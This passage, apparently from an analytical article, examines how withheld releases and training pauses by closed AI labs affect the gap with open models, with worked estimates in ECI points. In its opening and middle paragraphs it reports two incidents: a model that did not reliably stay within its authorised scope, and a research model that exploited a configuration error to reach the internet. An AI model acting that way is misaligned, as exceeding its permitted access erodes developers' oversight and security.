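Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the company's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

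OpenAI's best public flagship did not improve for two and a half months, although the company's research continued. The released frontier still advanced because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both surpassed GPT-6 Astra. One company's decision to withhold a model has little effect on the measured gap if its rivals release something better. But according to Mills, some employees now want their companies to keep all future frontier models for internal use. If all the leading companies did that, open models could catch up with every closed model on sale while falling further behind the companies' internal models.

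### What a pause does to the gap

Pausing training, unlike withholding a finished model, slows the lab itself. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security, but the article doesn't give the delay's length.

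A pause at the frontier can narrow the gap because open developers keep working, even if each side keeps all its chips and later trains the models it had planned. At 14 ECI points a year, an 11-day pause would narrow the gap by only about 0.4 points, far too little to see in the data.

A longer pause by every closed leader would be visible. Suppose they all stopped for three months when the score gap was 8 points and the lag was six months. If open developers kept up their usual pace, the score gap would shrink to 4.5 points by the end of the pause. The backward-looking lag would again change later, falling to three months only after open models passed the level where the frontier had stopped, three months after the pause ended.

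The closed leaders might recover some of that time by using the idle chips for experiments. Open developers might also slow down without newer closed models to learn from. If the leaders kept training but postponed their releases, the score gap would narrow in the same way but reopen as soon as they released the withheld models.

As a more lasting alternative to a pause, Pachocki has proposed that frontier developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. If only the closed leaders agreed, open developers could catch up and then exceed the limits. Including every developer would be difficult, partly because, as Mowshowitz notes, perplexity scores from different developers aren't directly comparable. The scores depend on a model's training data and how it splits text into tokens.
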